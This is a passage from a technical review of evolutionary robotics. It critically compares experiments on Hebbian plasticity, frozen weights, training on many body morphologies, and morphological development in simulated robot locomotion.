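Pausing the learning rule partway through a walk should help show whether the changing weights are learning the new body or driving the gait. The robot should keep walking if the network has already found suitable weights, but stumble if the gait depends on the weights continuing to change. Researchers have tried this on several simulated robots, with conflicting results.

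### Fixed points and cycles

Hebbian Attractor Networks (HANs) can behave in either way, depending on how their rules run. They are plastic networks with the same normalisation as the beetle-like robot's, which keeps every weight between −1 and 1. An attractor is a state, or a repeating series of states, that a system approaches from many starting points. If w(t) is the list of all the weights at step t, the network is at a fixed point when

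w(t + 1) = w(t)

and on a limit cycle when the weights keep changing but repeat after some period T:

w(t + T) = w(t).

An ordinary ABCD rule updates the weights at every step, using the neurons' activity at that instant. A HAN can wait several steps between updates and use each neuron's average activity over the last M steps. Its developers varied both the time between updates and M.

Averaging a neuron's activity over a stride can stop a weight from oscillating with the gait. Suppose one stride takes 20 time steps, the neuron's activity follows a cosine wave over the stride, and the rule adds a tenth of that activity to the weight at each step. Ignoring normalisation, the weight swings over a range of about 0.63 in every stride. If the rule instead uses the average over 20 steps, the highs and lows cancel and the weight stays constant. However, the average doesn't preserve when in the stride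 the neuron was active.

The table gives the convergence that the researchers measured, where higher percentages mean that the weights settled more.

| Steps averaged (M) | 5 updates per second | 10 updates per second | 20 updates per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.4% | 21.9% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 64.9% | 16.1% | 17.8% |
| 4 | 81.7% | 55.0% | 36.6% |
| 10 | 94.4% | 75.7% | 66.0% |
| 20 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.9% |

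Very slow updates made the weights converge even without averaging, but the robots performed worse. Averaging over four or more steps reduced that loss.

These settings encourage fixed points but do not guarantee them. The researchers also evolved 60 controllers for a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, and classified the results with a convergence cut-off. Of the 30 controllers that updated their weights at every step, 22 walked steadily, all with cycling weights. Of the 30 that updated at every tenth step and averaged over 20 steps, 25 walked steadily, but the weights reached a fixed point in only nine of them and still cycled in the other 16.

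Whether the weights form an attractor also depends on normalisation. Without it, the weights on HalfCheetah grew indefinitely and formed no clear attractor at any update setting. Oja's rule, which shrinks a weight faster when the receiving neuron is more active, kept the weights within limits, but they drifted instead of settling or repeating. Limiting the weights is therefore not enough to produce an attractor.

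### Pausing the updates

In HANs that updated at every step, the weights and motor commands oscillated at closely matching frequencies. When the researchers paused the updates 20 seconds into a run, the reward dropped sharply and the robot could no longer move. HANs that had reached a fixed point kept their gait.

The researchers concluded that evolution had tuned a rhythm shared by the weights and the body, and had not produced a mechanism for learning. That conclusion fits the cycling networks well, because their weights never reached a setting that worked when held fixed.

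It is less clear that the fixed-point networks learned anything about the body. In one test, a robot ran into a hanging 50 kg pendulum, which had not appeared in training. The weights changed briefly after the collision, then returned almost exactly to their previous values. This stability is useful, and it makes sense because the body had not changed. In another test, the researchers started one set of rules from five different sets of random weights, and the weights always converged to the same small region.

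The rules may therefore store a single set of weights and rebuild it in every trial. To make a robot switch between three running speeds, the researchers had to load a different set of evolved coefficients for each speed. The weights then moved to a new fixed point, but the trigger came from outside the network. Learning a new body would require the same rules to produce different weights on different bodies.

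### Frozen networks that kept walking

Najarro and Risi found that their Ant needed only 30 to 80 updates to reach weights that worked. If they froze the weights after that, the robot still walked well. Its rules had run at every step until then, as had the rules in the HANs that stopped walking when their weights were frozen.

Their network also recovered from direct interference. When they forced all its outputs to the maximum for 100 steps, the robot was walking well again about 50 steps after the forcing ended. When they set a third of the weights to zero, the weights had recovered ten steps later. This is good evidence that the rules can rebuild working weights, but the body stayed the same throughout, as it did with the pendulum.

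Ferigo, Iacca and colleagues, in *Evolving Hebbian Learning Rules in Voxel-based Soft Robots*, went further and argued that their controllers showed "true" learning. Their simulated robots were made of soft squares, called voxels, which expanded and contracted to move the body. One robot was a ten-voxel biped and the other was a worm of seven voxels in a row. Each connection had its own A, B, C and D, all connections shared a learning rate of 0.01, and every weight started at zero.

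Ferigo and colleagues counted a change as true learning if the robot could still use it after the weight updates stopped. They saved the weights at every second of a 60-second run, then tested each saved set on a new hilly terrain with the updates switched off. Weights from the start of the run produced little movement. Weights saved after about five seconds of updates worked well for the worm, while the biped needed 10 to 20 seconds.

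Ferigo and colleagues then evolved controllers with normalised weights, dividing each neuron's incoming weights by their Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). These robots moved at least as fast as before while the weights kept updating, but their median speed was close to zero with frozen weights, no matter when the freezing happened. The researchers accepted that these controllers had not truly learned. The neurons' activity repeated at the frequency of the gait, which suggested that the changing weights and the soft body formed a single moving system.

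| Controller | Limit on weights | Updates | With updates off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Najarro and Risi's Ant | none | every step | walks well after 30–80 updates |
| Soft robots | none | every step | move well after 5–20 s |
| Soft robots, normalised | Euclidean norm | every step | almost no movement |
| HAN, cycling | largest weight | every step | stops |
| HAN, fixed point | largest weight | slower, averaged | keeps walking |

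### Why a limit on the weights changes the result

Normalisation explains much of the conflict. The HAN researchers describe Najarro and Risi's method as normalised, but only the car-racing agent used normalisation, and the Ant's weights had no limit. Ferigo and colleagues provide the best evidence that normalisation matters, because they changed it while keeping the robots, task and optimiser the same.

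Changing a weight matters less when the weight is already very large, because the neurons' squashing function, tanh, levels off near −1 and 1. With an input of 0.5 and a weight of 10, a neuron's output is tanh(5), or 0.9999. Reducing the weight to 9 lowers the output only to 0.9998. In a normalised network, reducing a weight by the same amount, from 0.8 to −0.2, would take the output from 0.38 to −0.10. A weight in an unlimited network can therefore oscillate with almost no effect on the robot, while a similar oscillation in a normalised network can reverse a motor command.

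Ferigo and colleagues observed that some of the soft robots' weights grew into the hundreds and most neurons' outputs were close to −1 or 1, so the network behaved almost like a set of switches. Nobody has reported the same measurement for Najarro and Risi's Ant, but outputs near these limits would explain how its weights could follow an oscillating path even though freezing them did little harm.

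The fixed-point HANs show that a controller with limited weights does not always depend on continued updates. That dependence seems to require both limited weights and updates fast enough to follow the stride. Network size may also matter. The HANs for the benchmark robots had 16 hidden neurons, while Najarro and Risi's Ant network had 192. A small network may benefit more from using its changing weights to help drive the gait, but this is untested because no experiment has varied size and normalisation together.

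The plastic network on the physical beetle-like robot also normalised its weights and updated them at every step. Its success is therefore weak evidence that the weights converged to values suited to the physical robot.

### What a successful freeze leaves open

Ferigo and colleagues' definition of learning is too broad to show whether a robot has learned a new body. It requires only that the final weights work without further updates, not that the robot's experience determined them.

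A rule could pass this test without using sensor input. If A, B and C are zero and D is 1, a weight in the soft robots increases by 0.01 at each of 60 steps per second. After ten seconds it reaches 6, or −6 if D is −1, which is large enough to push a neuron's output close to its limit for many inputs. A set of such rules would gradually build the same network of switch-like neurons on every body. Freezing the weights early would leave the robot almost still, and freezing them later would let it move, as in the experiment.

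*Towards adaptive neural networks* (Ferigo, 2024) reports that plastic soft robots moved faster after 30 seconds than at the start, and that robots with a lower learning rate took longer to reach the same speed. These results confirm that the updates gradually built up useful behaviour, but a steady drift in the weights, unrelated to the body, would produce the same pattern.

The evolved rules probably used some sensor information, since A, B and C were free to differ from zero. Exchanging weights between bodies would test whether that information was about the body. A researcher could run the same rules on an intact Ant and an injured one, freeze the resulting weights, and try each set of weights on both Ants. Each set should work best on the Ant it came from if the network had learned its body, but if both sets worked equally well on both Ants, the rules would have found one broadly useful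 gait. None of the freezing experiments included this exchange.

Ferigo and colleagues tested their controllers on damage by giving every voxel a 50 per cent chance of breaking halfway through each run. Broken voxels no longer responded to commands. With this damage, over ten runs of evolution, the plastic controllers were significantly faster than static ones on new terrain in all six combinations of two bodies and three sets of sensors. Without damage, they were significantly faster in only three. This is strong evidence that plasticity helped in this setting, at least compared with a static network that has no memory.

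The same kind of damage occurred during evolution, although Ferigo and colleagues call it unforeseen. Each of the worm's seven voxels can be broken or working, which gives 128 equally likely combinations. With 20,000 trials in each run of evolution, each combination would have come up about 156 times. The biped has 1,024 combinations, or about 20 trials for each. The damage in the final test had therefore almost certainly come up during evolution, though the terrains were new.

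The freezing results also came from undamaged robots. Freezing some robots' weights just before the voxels broke, and comparing those robots with others whose weights kept updating, would show how much of the advantage came from changes made after the damage.

### Oscillating weights on injured Ants

In the HAN experiments with injured Ants, PPO did better than the HANs on the intact and front-leg-injured bodies used in training, but worse on the held-out rear-leg injuries. The HANs came from 15 runs at each of two update settings.

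The weights of every HAN ended up cycling, even with slow updates and long averages, and the two settings did not differ significantly in performance. The controllers that coped best with the new injuries were therefore ones that stop walking when the updates stop, at least on the benchmark robots.

Weights that drive a gait can still help on a new body. If a shortened leg touches the ground late, the sensor readings change late, and so do the weights. The weights' cycle could then shift to match the new timing, even if the weights never settle at values that encode the injury. The researchers suggest that oscillation may help in this way, but they did not test it. A test could record the changing weights on an intact Ant and replay them on an injured one. If the injured Ant walked just as well with the replayed weights, their cycle did not need to respond to the injury.

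PPO also trained for only one billion simulated steps, compared with six billion for each HAN. An evolution strategy learns only from the total score of each trial, so it generally needs more steps than PPO, and equal numbers would not have made the comparison fair. PPO's lead on the training bodies suggests that it had trained enough on those. Five billion more steps might have improved its performance on the rear-leg injuries or made it even more specialised.

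A more serious gap is that the injury test did not include a static network evolved by the same strategy as the HANs. PPO differs from the HANs in both its optimiser and its fixed weights, so either could explain the results. The researchers had already evolved static networks and gated recurrent units for their benchmark tasks, with about as many parameters as the HANs. On HalfCheetah, the static network had 1,830 parameters, the gated recurrent unit 1,893 and the HAN 1,840. Including those networks in the injury test would have separated the effect of plasticity from the effects of evolution and memory.

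### When the physics changes mid-trial

Changing the physics during a trial lets researchers compare the same controller before and after the change. Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets did this with CartPole in *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026), using trials of up to 500 steps. They generated 50,000 small recurrent networks from random genomes. Each genome had 54 numbers that controlled simulated chemicals, which guided how cells divided and connected.

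The networks had working weights before any plasticity, so a researcher could switch the rule on or off without leaving the controller helpless. One rule applied to every connection:

change in w = η·x_i·x_j − λ·w

Here x_i and x_j are the activities of the two neurons, and λ makes the weight decay. If η is negative, the rule is anti-Hebbian, so it weakens a connection when both neurons are active. Medvid and colleagues tried 75 combinations of η and λ on all 50,000 networks (3.75 million evaluations), but kept the physics constant.

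The tests with changing physics used the 2,362 networks that had reached at least a moderate score. At step 200, either gravity doubled or the pole became ten times heavier, and the network received no signal of the change. Medvid and colleagues tried 22 settings of the rule on each network and kept the best. They also repeated the test with plasticity switched off until the change.

| Measure | Gravity doubled | Pole ten times heavier |
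|---|---|---|
| Extra benefit of plasticity compared with constant physics | 8.8 to 18.7 points | near zero |
| Benefit if switched on only at the change | 59.9 points | 53.9 points |
| Size of weight changes after the change, relative to before | 1.13 | 0.82 to 0.93 |

The last two benefits are for networks that scored 350 to 450 without plasticity under constant physics. Medvid and colleagues interpret these benefits as pure adaptation within a trial, because the rule could not help before the change. But the same kind of network gained 60.6 points from plasticity when the physics never changed, so switching the rule on at step 200 might improve an imperfect controller whether or not the pole had become heavier. The right control would have been to switch it on at the same step under constant physics.

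The first row is better evidence of adaptation because it subtracts the benefit under constant physics. It supports adaptation to stronger gravity but not to the heavier pole, and only the heavier pole changes the body. The weight changes are consistent with this, since they became larger when gravity doubled and smaller when the pole gained mass.

Choosing the best of 22 settings for each network also makes the gains look larger than an engineer could expect. In the tests with constant physics, Medvid and colleagues checked for luck by choosing settings on half of the trials and scoring them on the other half, and 74 to 92 per cent of the advantage remained. This check does not show what an engineer could expect after an unforeseen change, because the researchers chose each network's setting after seeing how it performed under the new physics. Using the same setting for every network would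 have lost 86 per cent of the gain in this group under constant physics.

### The random-network control

Anti-Hebbian rules beat Hebbian ones in networks that already balanced the pole fairly well. To check whether this depended on how the networks had grown, Medvid and colleagues made 11,810 random recurrent networks with the same numbers of neurons and connections as the grown ones. Only 65 balanced the pole competently, but in those 65 the advantage of anti-Hebbian rules was larger. Among networks that scored 350 to 450, it was 1.67 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 in the grown networks.

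The advantage therefore seems to be general to small recurrent networks on this task. Medvid and colleagues suggest that anti-Hebbian updates keep weights from growing out of control, while Hebbian updates reinforce activity that is already strong. If so, much of the benefit under constant physics comes from moderating the network's responses, which it can do without learning anything about the pole.

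How much each network needed its own setting did depend on growth. With one setting for all, the random networks lost 40 per cent of their possible gain, less than half the loss in the grown ones. Both comparisons are uncertain, because only 18 random networks were in this group and their weights came from a different distribution. The control also used constant physics, so it cannot show whether random networks adapt to a change as well as grown ones do.

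Finally, Medvid and colleagues used evolution to choose the rule along with the network. They tested it on Acrobot, the task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, and doubled the mass of the lower part at step 50. Over 30 runs of each kind, median final fitness was 0.775 with plasticity and 0.786 without it, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Evolution with plasticity took about three times as many generations to reach a fitness of 0.75.

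In Medvid and colleagues' earlier tests, most Acrobot networks had improved with a plasticity rule tuned to them, so useful rules existed. Evolution instead found fixed networks that tolerated the heavier pendulum. They relate this to a theory that a fixed strategy can outperform learning that takes too long to help within a trial. They add that 200 generations may have been too few for evolution to find and exploit a useful rule.

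## Evolving one controller over many leg sizes

Triebold and Yaman tried to make small static networks tolerate altered bodies by evolving them on up to 64 versions of the same robot. The networks had no memory and received no measurements of the body, so one set of weights had to work on every version.

### A different body in each generation

Triebold and Yaman used CartPole, the Ant, and two simulated two-legged robots, Bipedal Walker and Walker2D. They varied the length and mass of the pole in CartPole and two leg dimensions in the other tasks. The training bodies formed a square grid of 1, 16, 25, 49 or 64 bodies, with 30 runs for each grid size in each task. For the Ant, the grid started with upper legs of 0.2 units and lower legs of 0.4, and both increased in steps of 0.1. The upper legs therefore ranged from 0.2 to 0.5 in the set of 16 bodies and from 0.2 to 0.9 in the set of 64.

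The optimiser was xNES, an evolution strategy that adjusts the size and shape of its random variations during the search.

1. Take one body from the training set and score every candidate on it.
2. Shift the search towards the candidates that did well on that body.
3. Test the best candidate on all the training bodies and calculate its mean score.
4. Save that candidate if its mean beats the best so far.
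5. Return to step 1 with another body.

Testing only the best candidate on all 64 bodies saves a lot of computation. The Ant's network has 728 weights, for which xNES uses 23 candidates by default. Scoring each candidate on one body and then testing the best on all 64 takes 87 trials per generation, whereas scoring every candidate on all 64 would take 1,472.

Each generation improves the controller on only one body. Small steps, combined over the whole grid, have nearly the same effect as improving the average score, but a large step that helps on one body may undo progress on another. To guard against this, the method keeps a new controller only if its average score on all the training bodies is higher.

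### Splitting off the difficult bodies

If the average score doesn't improve for a set number of generations, the algorithm removes every body on which the best controller scores more than one standard deviation below its mean. Evolution continues on the remaining bodies, then starts again from scratch on the removed ones. This repeats until no bodies are left over or the run reaches 5,000 generations. A run can end with several controllers, each controlling the bodies in part of the grid.

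Suppose a controller scores 1,000, 950, 900, 850 and 300 on five bodies. The mean is 800 and the standard deviation about 255, so the algorithm removes the body with a score of 300. If progress stalls again with the other scores unchanged, the mean is now 925 and the standard deviation about 56, so the algorithm removes the body with a score of 850, although the controller handles it nearly as well as the others. If a controller scored 100 on all five bodies, the algorithm would remove none of them. The algorithm therefore removes bodies that are unusually hard for a controller compared with the rest of the set, which can include bodies it controls well.

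Triebold and Yaman also tried cut-offs of two and three standard deviations, but these removed too few bodies to keep the average high. CartPole never needed a split. On Bipedal Walker, a few runs produced a single controller for the whole grid, but many split it.

The algorithm splits the training bodies among several controllers, but Triebold and Yaman do not say which one should control a body that was not in the grid. An engineer could measure the new body's legs and pick the controller evolved on the most similar bodies, but the method is supposed to work without such measurements. Trying every controller on the new body and keeping the best would use that body to choose the controller, so it would no longer be held out.

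How a specialist controller is chosen for each body can greatly affect how well a generalist compares. Suppose one controller scores 2,000 on long-legged Ants and 200 on short-legged ones, and another does the reverse. Always choosing the better one gives an average of 2,000, while choosing at random gives 1,100. A generalist that scored 1,400 on both kinds would beat random choice but fall well short of the ideal choice.

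### One training body against 64

Triebold and Yaman's optimiser minimised the negative of the reward, so their published scores are negative. The table reverses the signs, so that higher scores are better, and gives medians over 30 runs.

| Task | Standard body, trained on 1 | Standard body, trained on 64 | Nearby bodies, trained on 1 | Nearby bodies, trained on 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,482 | 562 | 588 | 1,998 |
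| Walker2D | 2,420 | 843 | 312 | 930 |
| CartPole | 1,000 | 1,000 | 670 | 896 |

Controllers trained on 64 bodies scored more than 60 per cent lower than the specialist on the standard Ant and Walker2D, but roughly three times as high on nearby bodies. Bipedal Walker followed the same pattern, but its median on nearby bodies rose only slightly, within a range of 162 to 196 points. Each condition had 30 runs, so these results are much less sensitive to chance than the comparisons of plastic networks based on three or five runs.

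However, the loss on the standard body may overstate how much the bodies conflict. A specialist spent all its generations on one body, while a generalist that used the full 5,000 generations spent about 78 on each of 64 bodies. Triebold and Yaman acknowledge that time spent on other bodies could have gone into the standard one.

The Ant generalists were also more useful than the Walker2D generalists. Triebold and Yaman counted 1,800 points as good performance on both robots. The Ant generalists passed that level on nearby bodies, but the Walker2D generalists reached only about half of it. Choosing a Walker2D generalist would therefore mean accepting a poor gait on many bodies instead of a good gait on one.

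The gains on nearby bodies are harder to interpret because the nearby test set included the training bodies and every body within a fixed distance of them, so it grew with the training set. The Ant scores of 588 and 1,998 are averages over different sets of bodies, and the higher score includes 64 bodies on which the controllers had trained.

Leg size may also have affected the Ant scores. The standard Ant's lower leg, at 0.4 units, is the shortest in the grid, so a larger training set adds Ants with longer legs. Longer legs can cover more ground with each stride, which might be why the 64-body controllers scored more than three times as much on nearby Ants as on the standard one. Dividing each score by the score of a specialist evolved on the same body would remove this effect.

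The CartPole comparison is fairer because every controller was tested on the same wide set of 324 poles. Controllers trained on one pole kept an average of 37 per cent of these poles upright for at least 800 of 1,000 steps. Training on 64 poles raised this average to 69 per cent and the median score over the same set from 420 to 765.

The 324 poles provide fewer than 324 separate tests, though. In one example, a controller trained on a single pole failed whenever the length exceeded 0.4 units but coped with many different masses. If mass hardly matters, testing poles that differ only in mass is close to repeating the same test.

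In this experiment, the larger training sets also covered a wider range of bodies, so either the number or the range could explain the improvement. Training on 64 bodies within the range of the 16-body set would separate the two effects. Research on much larger families of robots, including *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), finds that adding training bodies improves performance on unseen ones.

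Generalists do not always lose as much performance as these did. *UniLegs* (2025) trained a PPO specialist for each of several legged robots, then trained one policy to imitate them all. When the policy was a transformer, a network that uses attention to combine information from different parts of its input, it kept about 97 per cent of the specialists' scores on two training robots, ANYmal and Aliengo. A simpler network kept 89 per cent on ANYmal and 93 per cent on Aliengo. On the Unitree Go2, which neither network had trained on, the transformer reached 73 per cent of a specialist's score and the simpler network reached 69 per cent. Small networks and limited training time therefore probably caused part of the loss on the Ant and Walker2D, although the robots and training methods are too different for a direct comparison.

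### Sampling near the edges

Barba, Yaman and Iacca (2024), in *The Effect of Training Schedules on Morphological Robustness and Generalization*, kept using one body per generation but dropped the splitting, so each run produced a single controller. They separated bodies inside the training range from bodies beyond it. For Bipedal Walker, one leg measurement ranged from 7 to 17 in training and the other from 24 to 44. In the test bodies beyond this range, the first measurement was 3 to 6 or 18 to 21, and the second was 16 to 23 or 45 to 52.

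Barba and colleagues selected each run's final controller by its average score on 36 validation bodies from inside the training range. The bodies beyond that range were held out of both training and selection. Scores inside the range are less independent, because the selection used bodies from that range.

On Bipedal Walker, Barba and colleagues compared several ways of drawing the training bodies. They drew them uniformly from the whole range, from Gaussian and Cauchy distributions centred on the middle, at random from a fixed grid of 36, and from a Beta distribution that favours the edges. Let x be the position of a measurement within its range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. With both of its parameters set to 0.1, the Beta distribution has a probability density proportional to

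x^(−0.9) × (1 − x)^(−0.9),

which rises steeply towards both ends. About 75 per cent of draws land in the outermost 5 per cent at either end of the range, compared with 10 per cent under uniform sampling. Since the two leg measurements are independent, about 57 per cent of the training bodies are close to an extreme in both.

Beyond the training range, the Beta schedule had a median score of 36, significantly better than every other distribution. Inside the range it was the worst, with 219 points against 254 for uniform sampling, the best.

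Bodies drawn near the edges resemble the test bodies, as Barba and colleagues point out. A leg measurement of 17 is in the training range and 18 is in the test set, so much of the training under the Beta schedule uses bodies very close to the test bodies. Its success is good evidence that training close to the expected change helps, but little evidence about changes that are much larger or of another kind, such as a locked joint. An engineer who expected measurements of 18 could also widen the training range to include them.

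Even with the best schedule, the robot walked badly outside the training range. Triebold and Yaman counted 250 points as good performance on Bipedal Walker, although they allowed longer trials. In *AnyBody* (2025), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, policies could likewise generalise to new robots within the training range, but struggled with more extreme robots and new combinations of parts.

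### Ordered, random and chosen bodies

Barba and colleagues also tested whether the order of the bodies matters by comparing two schedules that used the same 36 training bodies. One chose a body at random in each generation. The other went through the grid in order, so consecutive bodies were usually similar. It increased one measurement step by step, then the other, and returned to the smallest body at the end.

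A third method treated the choice of training body as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines to play. Each body is a machine, and the gambler wins if training on that body improves the controller. For each body k, the method keeps two numbers, α_k and β_k, which roughly count its recent wins and losses. It then repeats these steps.

1. For each body, draw a random value from a Beta distribution with parameters α_k and β_k.
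2. Train for one generation on the body with the highest value.
3. Count a win if the controller's average on the validation bodies is above its average over the previous ten generations, and a loss otherwise.
4. Move all the counts a little towards their starting values, then add the new win or loss.

Because the values are drawn at random, bodies with few wins still get some turns. Shrinking the old counts helps because a body that was useful early in training may stop being useful later. Suppose a body has α = 3 and β = 1, both counts started at 1, and each update first moves them a tenth of the way back to their starting values. After a win, the counts become 3.8 and 1, and the estimated chance of another win rises from 75 to 79 per cent. After a loss, they become 2.8 and 2, and the estimate falls to 58 per cent.

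The table gives median scores over 30 runs, again with the signs reversed. The random schedule has two entries for Walker2D because Barba and colleagues report different values in their two comparisons.

| Task | Test bodies | Random | Ordered | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bipedal Walker | inside range | 217 | 249 | 245 |
| Bipedal Walker | beyond range | −12 | 2 | −6 |
| Walker2D | inside range | 1,094 or 1,325 | 1,450 | 1,433 |
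| Walker2D | beyond range | 888 or 562 | 992 | 757 |
| Ant | inside range | 3,779 | 3,590 | 3,825 |
| Ant | beyond range | 2,139 | 2,375 | 2,170 |

The evidence that training order matters is weaker than Barba and colleagues suggest when they conclude that it has a significant effect. On Bipedal Walker and Walker2D, the ordered schedule had a higher median than the random one in all four comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant only for Bipedal Walker inside the training range. On the Ant, the ordered schedule did worse than the random one inside the range and better beyond it.

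Beyond the training range, the bandit had a statistically significant advantage over random selection only on Walker2D, where it scored 757 against 562. But when random selection was compared with the ordered schedule, it scored 888 on Walker2D, 131 points more than the bandit. Random selection's scores on the other two robots are nearly identical in both comparisons, so Barba and colleagues apparently used a different set of runs for Walker2D, and they do not explain why.

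If both sets of Walker2D runs used the same settings, medians over 30 runs can differ by 326 points by chance, so a lead of 195 is unconvincing. If the settings differed, the result depends on which set used the same settings as the bandit. Either way, the ordered schedule scored higher than the bandit, at 992, and needed no extra mechanism.

The bandit chose some bodies more often than others. On Walker2D, an even split would have given each body about 139 of the 5,000 generations, but the body chosen most often averaged 180 and the one chosen least often averaged 114. On Bipedal Walker, the bandit chose one body 135 times and another only 61. The bodies it chose most often there were not the hardest to control. Barba and colleagues suggest that it concentrated on bodies where the controller could still improve.

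Oh and colleagues instead select robots with low rewards more often during training, so that difficult ones, such as two-legged robots, get enough practice. That should work well if low rewards come from a lack of training, but the extra trials may achieve little if a body can't walk well or needs commands that conflict with those for the other bodies. The bandit's win-or-lose signal measures more directly whether training on a body helps, but it is noisy because a controller's average can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the latest body.

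### Bodies that grow during training

The ordered schedule starts with short legs and gradually lengthens them, somewhat like an animal growing up. Bongard (2011) made this comparison explicit in *Morphological change in machines accelerates the evolution of robust behavior*, where simulated robots started each trial as legless, eel-like bodies and grew four or six legs while moving towards a light 20 metres away.

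Evolution had four phases. In the first, the robot's legs grew throughout the trial. Once a controller reached the light, the next phase began. The legs reached full size after two thirds of the trial in the second phase and after one third in the third, and were full size from the start in the last. Bongard compared this procedure with four alternatives, including evolution on the adult body alone. He ran each of the five procedures 100 times for every combination of two robots and five light positions, for a total of 5,000 runs.

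Growth helped evolution find a successful adult controller faster for every position of the light in six-legged robots, but in four-legged robots the improvement was significant only for the hardest position. Controllers whose ancestors had run in growing bodies also lost less performance when small random disturbances affected the robot.

Bongard tested the controllers against these disturbances on the same adult body they had trained on. The experiment is therefore evidence that changing the body during training can help a controller cope with other disturbances, but not that it helps with a new body. *An Experiment in Morphological Development for Learning ANN Based Controllers* (2020) argues that researchers rarely define robustness clearly enough to compare their results. It measures robustness as a controller's performance after small changes to leg dimensions and joint range, which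 is closer to a test on unseen bodies.

Bongard suggests that growth makes controllers more robust because they have to work with many different relationships between movement and sensor readings. But growth also changed how the robots moved. A legless robot can only move by using its spine, and its legged descendants still relied more on the spine and less on the legs than robots evolved on the adult body. A gait driven by the spine might simply be harder to disturb. Comparing controllers with similar gaits but different ancestors would help distinguish these explanations.

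Growth within a trial was important to Bongard's result. When he lengthened the robots' legs only between phases, keeping each body fixed during its trial, evolution took longer than when the legs never changed. He attributes this to the abrupt change at the start of each phase, when the same commands produced different sensor readings.

Benureau and Tani (2022), in *Morphological Development at the Evolutionary Timescale*, got the opposite result when they changed body size between generations. Their simulated robots had six soft tentacles and started at half their adult size. They grew by 0.025 per cent of adult size each generation, reached full size after 2,000 generations and then evolved for 2,000 more. Muscle strength increased with the square of size and mass with the cube. Over 100 runs, the final adult robots travelled significantly further than robots evolved at adult size from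 the start.

The smaller changes between bodies may explain the difference. Bongard's robots went through only four bodies, while Benureau and Tani's changed almost imperceptibly each time. Benureau and Tani's robots also moved in a fixed rhythm defined by 24 numbers and had no sensors, so a new body could not give the controller unfamiliar readings. Benureau and Tani believe that growth helped evolution explore more gaits before settling on one. They measured success on the adult body, so their result is about finding a good controller for that body rather than generalising to others.

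### Bodies that respond to load

Kriegman, Cheney and colleagues (2018), in *Interoceptive robustness through environment-mediated morphological development*, did test altered bodies. They evolved soft robots within a grid of 10 × 10 × 10 cubes, choosing the robot's shape, the stiffness of each cube and the timing with which it expanded and contracted. In some robots, the stiffness k of a cube also changed during the trial according to

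dk/dt = α × dσ/dt,

where σ is the mechanical stress on the cube and α is an evolved number that sets how strongly and in which direction the cube responds. In another group, the cubes responded to pressure instead of stress. The stiffness of a third group stayed fixed.

Kriegman and colleagues did 20 runs for each group and took the best robot from each run. They switched off any changes in stiffness and replaced the evolved stiffness of the robot's cubes with random values. They did this ten times per robot and divided the distance it travelled with random stiffness by the distance it had travelled originally.

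The three groups had travelled about equally far in training. When given random stiffness, robots whose ancestors had responded to stress kept significantly more of their performance than the fixed-stiffness group, but robots whose ancestors had responded to pressure did not. Whether changing bodies during training makes robots more robust therefore depends on the kind of change. Kriegman and colleagues suggest that stress helped because it affected the whole body, while pressure was concentrated in small areas.

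The researchers had switched off the response to stress before the test, so the robots could not adapt to their new stiffness. They tolerated it, like Triebold and Yaman's static networks. But evolution had also shaped their bodies, so a controller for a fixed body shape might not benefit in the same way. Six of the 20 pressure-responsive robots had a shape that was fast but especially sensitive to stiffness, compared with two of the stress-responsive ones. That may explain part of the difference between those two groups, but it does not explain why the stress-responsive robots beat the ones with fixed stiffness, of which at most one had that shape.

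### How much variation evolution can tolerate

With too much variation, evolution could select controllers that were lucky rather than good. Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, measured when this happens on five simulated robots, including the Ant and a humanoid. They varied the robots' starting posture and added random noise to the motor commands but, despite the title, did not change the limbs.

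Their measure compares two rankings of the same candidates. Each candidate has two trials under different random conditions, and the impact of variation (IV) is the average change in rank, as a fraction of the largest possible change. It is zero if the rankings match and about 0.333 if they are unrelated. The share of useful information in the scores is then

(0.333 − IV) / 0.333.

With 40 candidates, an average change of ten places gives an IV of 10/39, or 0.26, and about 23 per cent useful information.

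Evolution worked with surprisingly little information. With the usual variation in starting posture and a reward suited to evolution, the share ranged from 25 per cent for the one-legged hopper to 3 per cent for the humanoid. Only the humanoid failed to walk, and reducing the variation in its starting posture from 0.1 to 0.03 let it walk in most runs.

The robots tolerated motor noise much better than changes in starting posture. Carvalho and Nolfi suggest that a controller can correct the effects of noise as they build up over a trial, whereas an unlucky starting posture may make the robot fall before the controller can respond. A changed leg combines both difficulties because it affects the robot from the first step and throughout the trial.

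Variation during evolution sometimes improved performance even in tests without noise. When the reward included a bonus for not falling, many robots learned to stand still. Robots evolved with strong motor noise were less likely to do this, and they outperformed robots evolved with weak noise even when both were tested with weak noise. Training a generalist could likewise make it harder for evolution to settle on a poor strategy that works on only one body.

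Averaging over more trials did not always help either. With up to ten trials per candidate, and no limit on the extra computation, scores improved for the hopper, the Ant and the humanoid, did not change significantly for HalfCheetah, and got worse for Walker2D. Carvalho and Nolfi suggest that averaging may favour mediocre but reliable gaits. If so, scoring every candidate on all 64 bodies might not beat Triebold and Yaman's faster method, even with unlimited computing time. Barba and colleagues report that controllers generalised better when evolved on one body per generation than when evolved to maximise the average over all bodies.

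Carvalho and Nolfi found that gradually increasing the noise, within a trial or over the generations, was no better than keeping it constant. They increased the amount of randomness, while the researchers who found benefits from ordered bodies on Bipedal Walker and from slow growth in Benureau and Tani's robots controlled which body came next, so the findings don't contradict each other.

In Carvalho and Nolfi's experiments, even posture and motor noise had very different effects. This casts doubt on their view that there is no reason to expect qualitatively different results from other kinds of variation. Changing bodies also affects the rankings differently in Triebold and Yaman's method, because all the candidates in a generation have the same body and none can rank higher just by getting an easy one.

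A version of the ranking measure could still be useful there. A researcher could rank the same candidates on two bodies and check whether the rankings differ more than they do between repeated trials on one body. If they differed much more, the two bodies would favour different controllers. That would be a more direct reason to split them than a low score on one of them.

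## Humanoid robots left out of training one at a time

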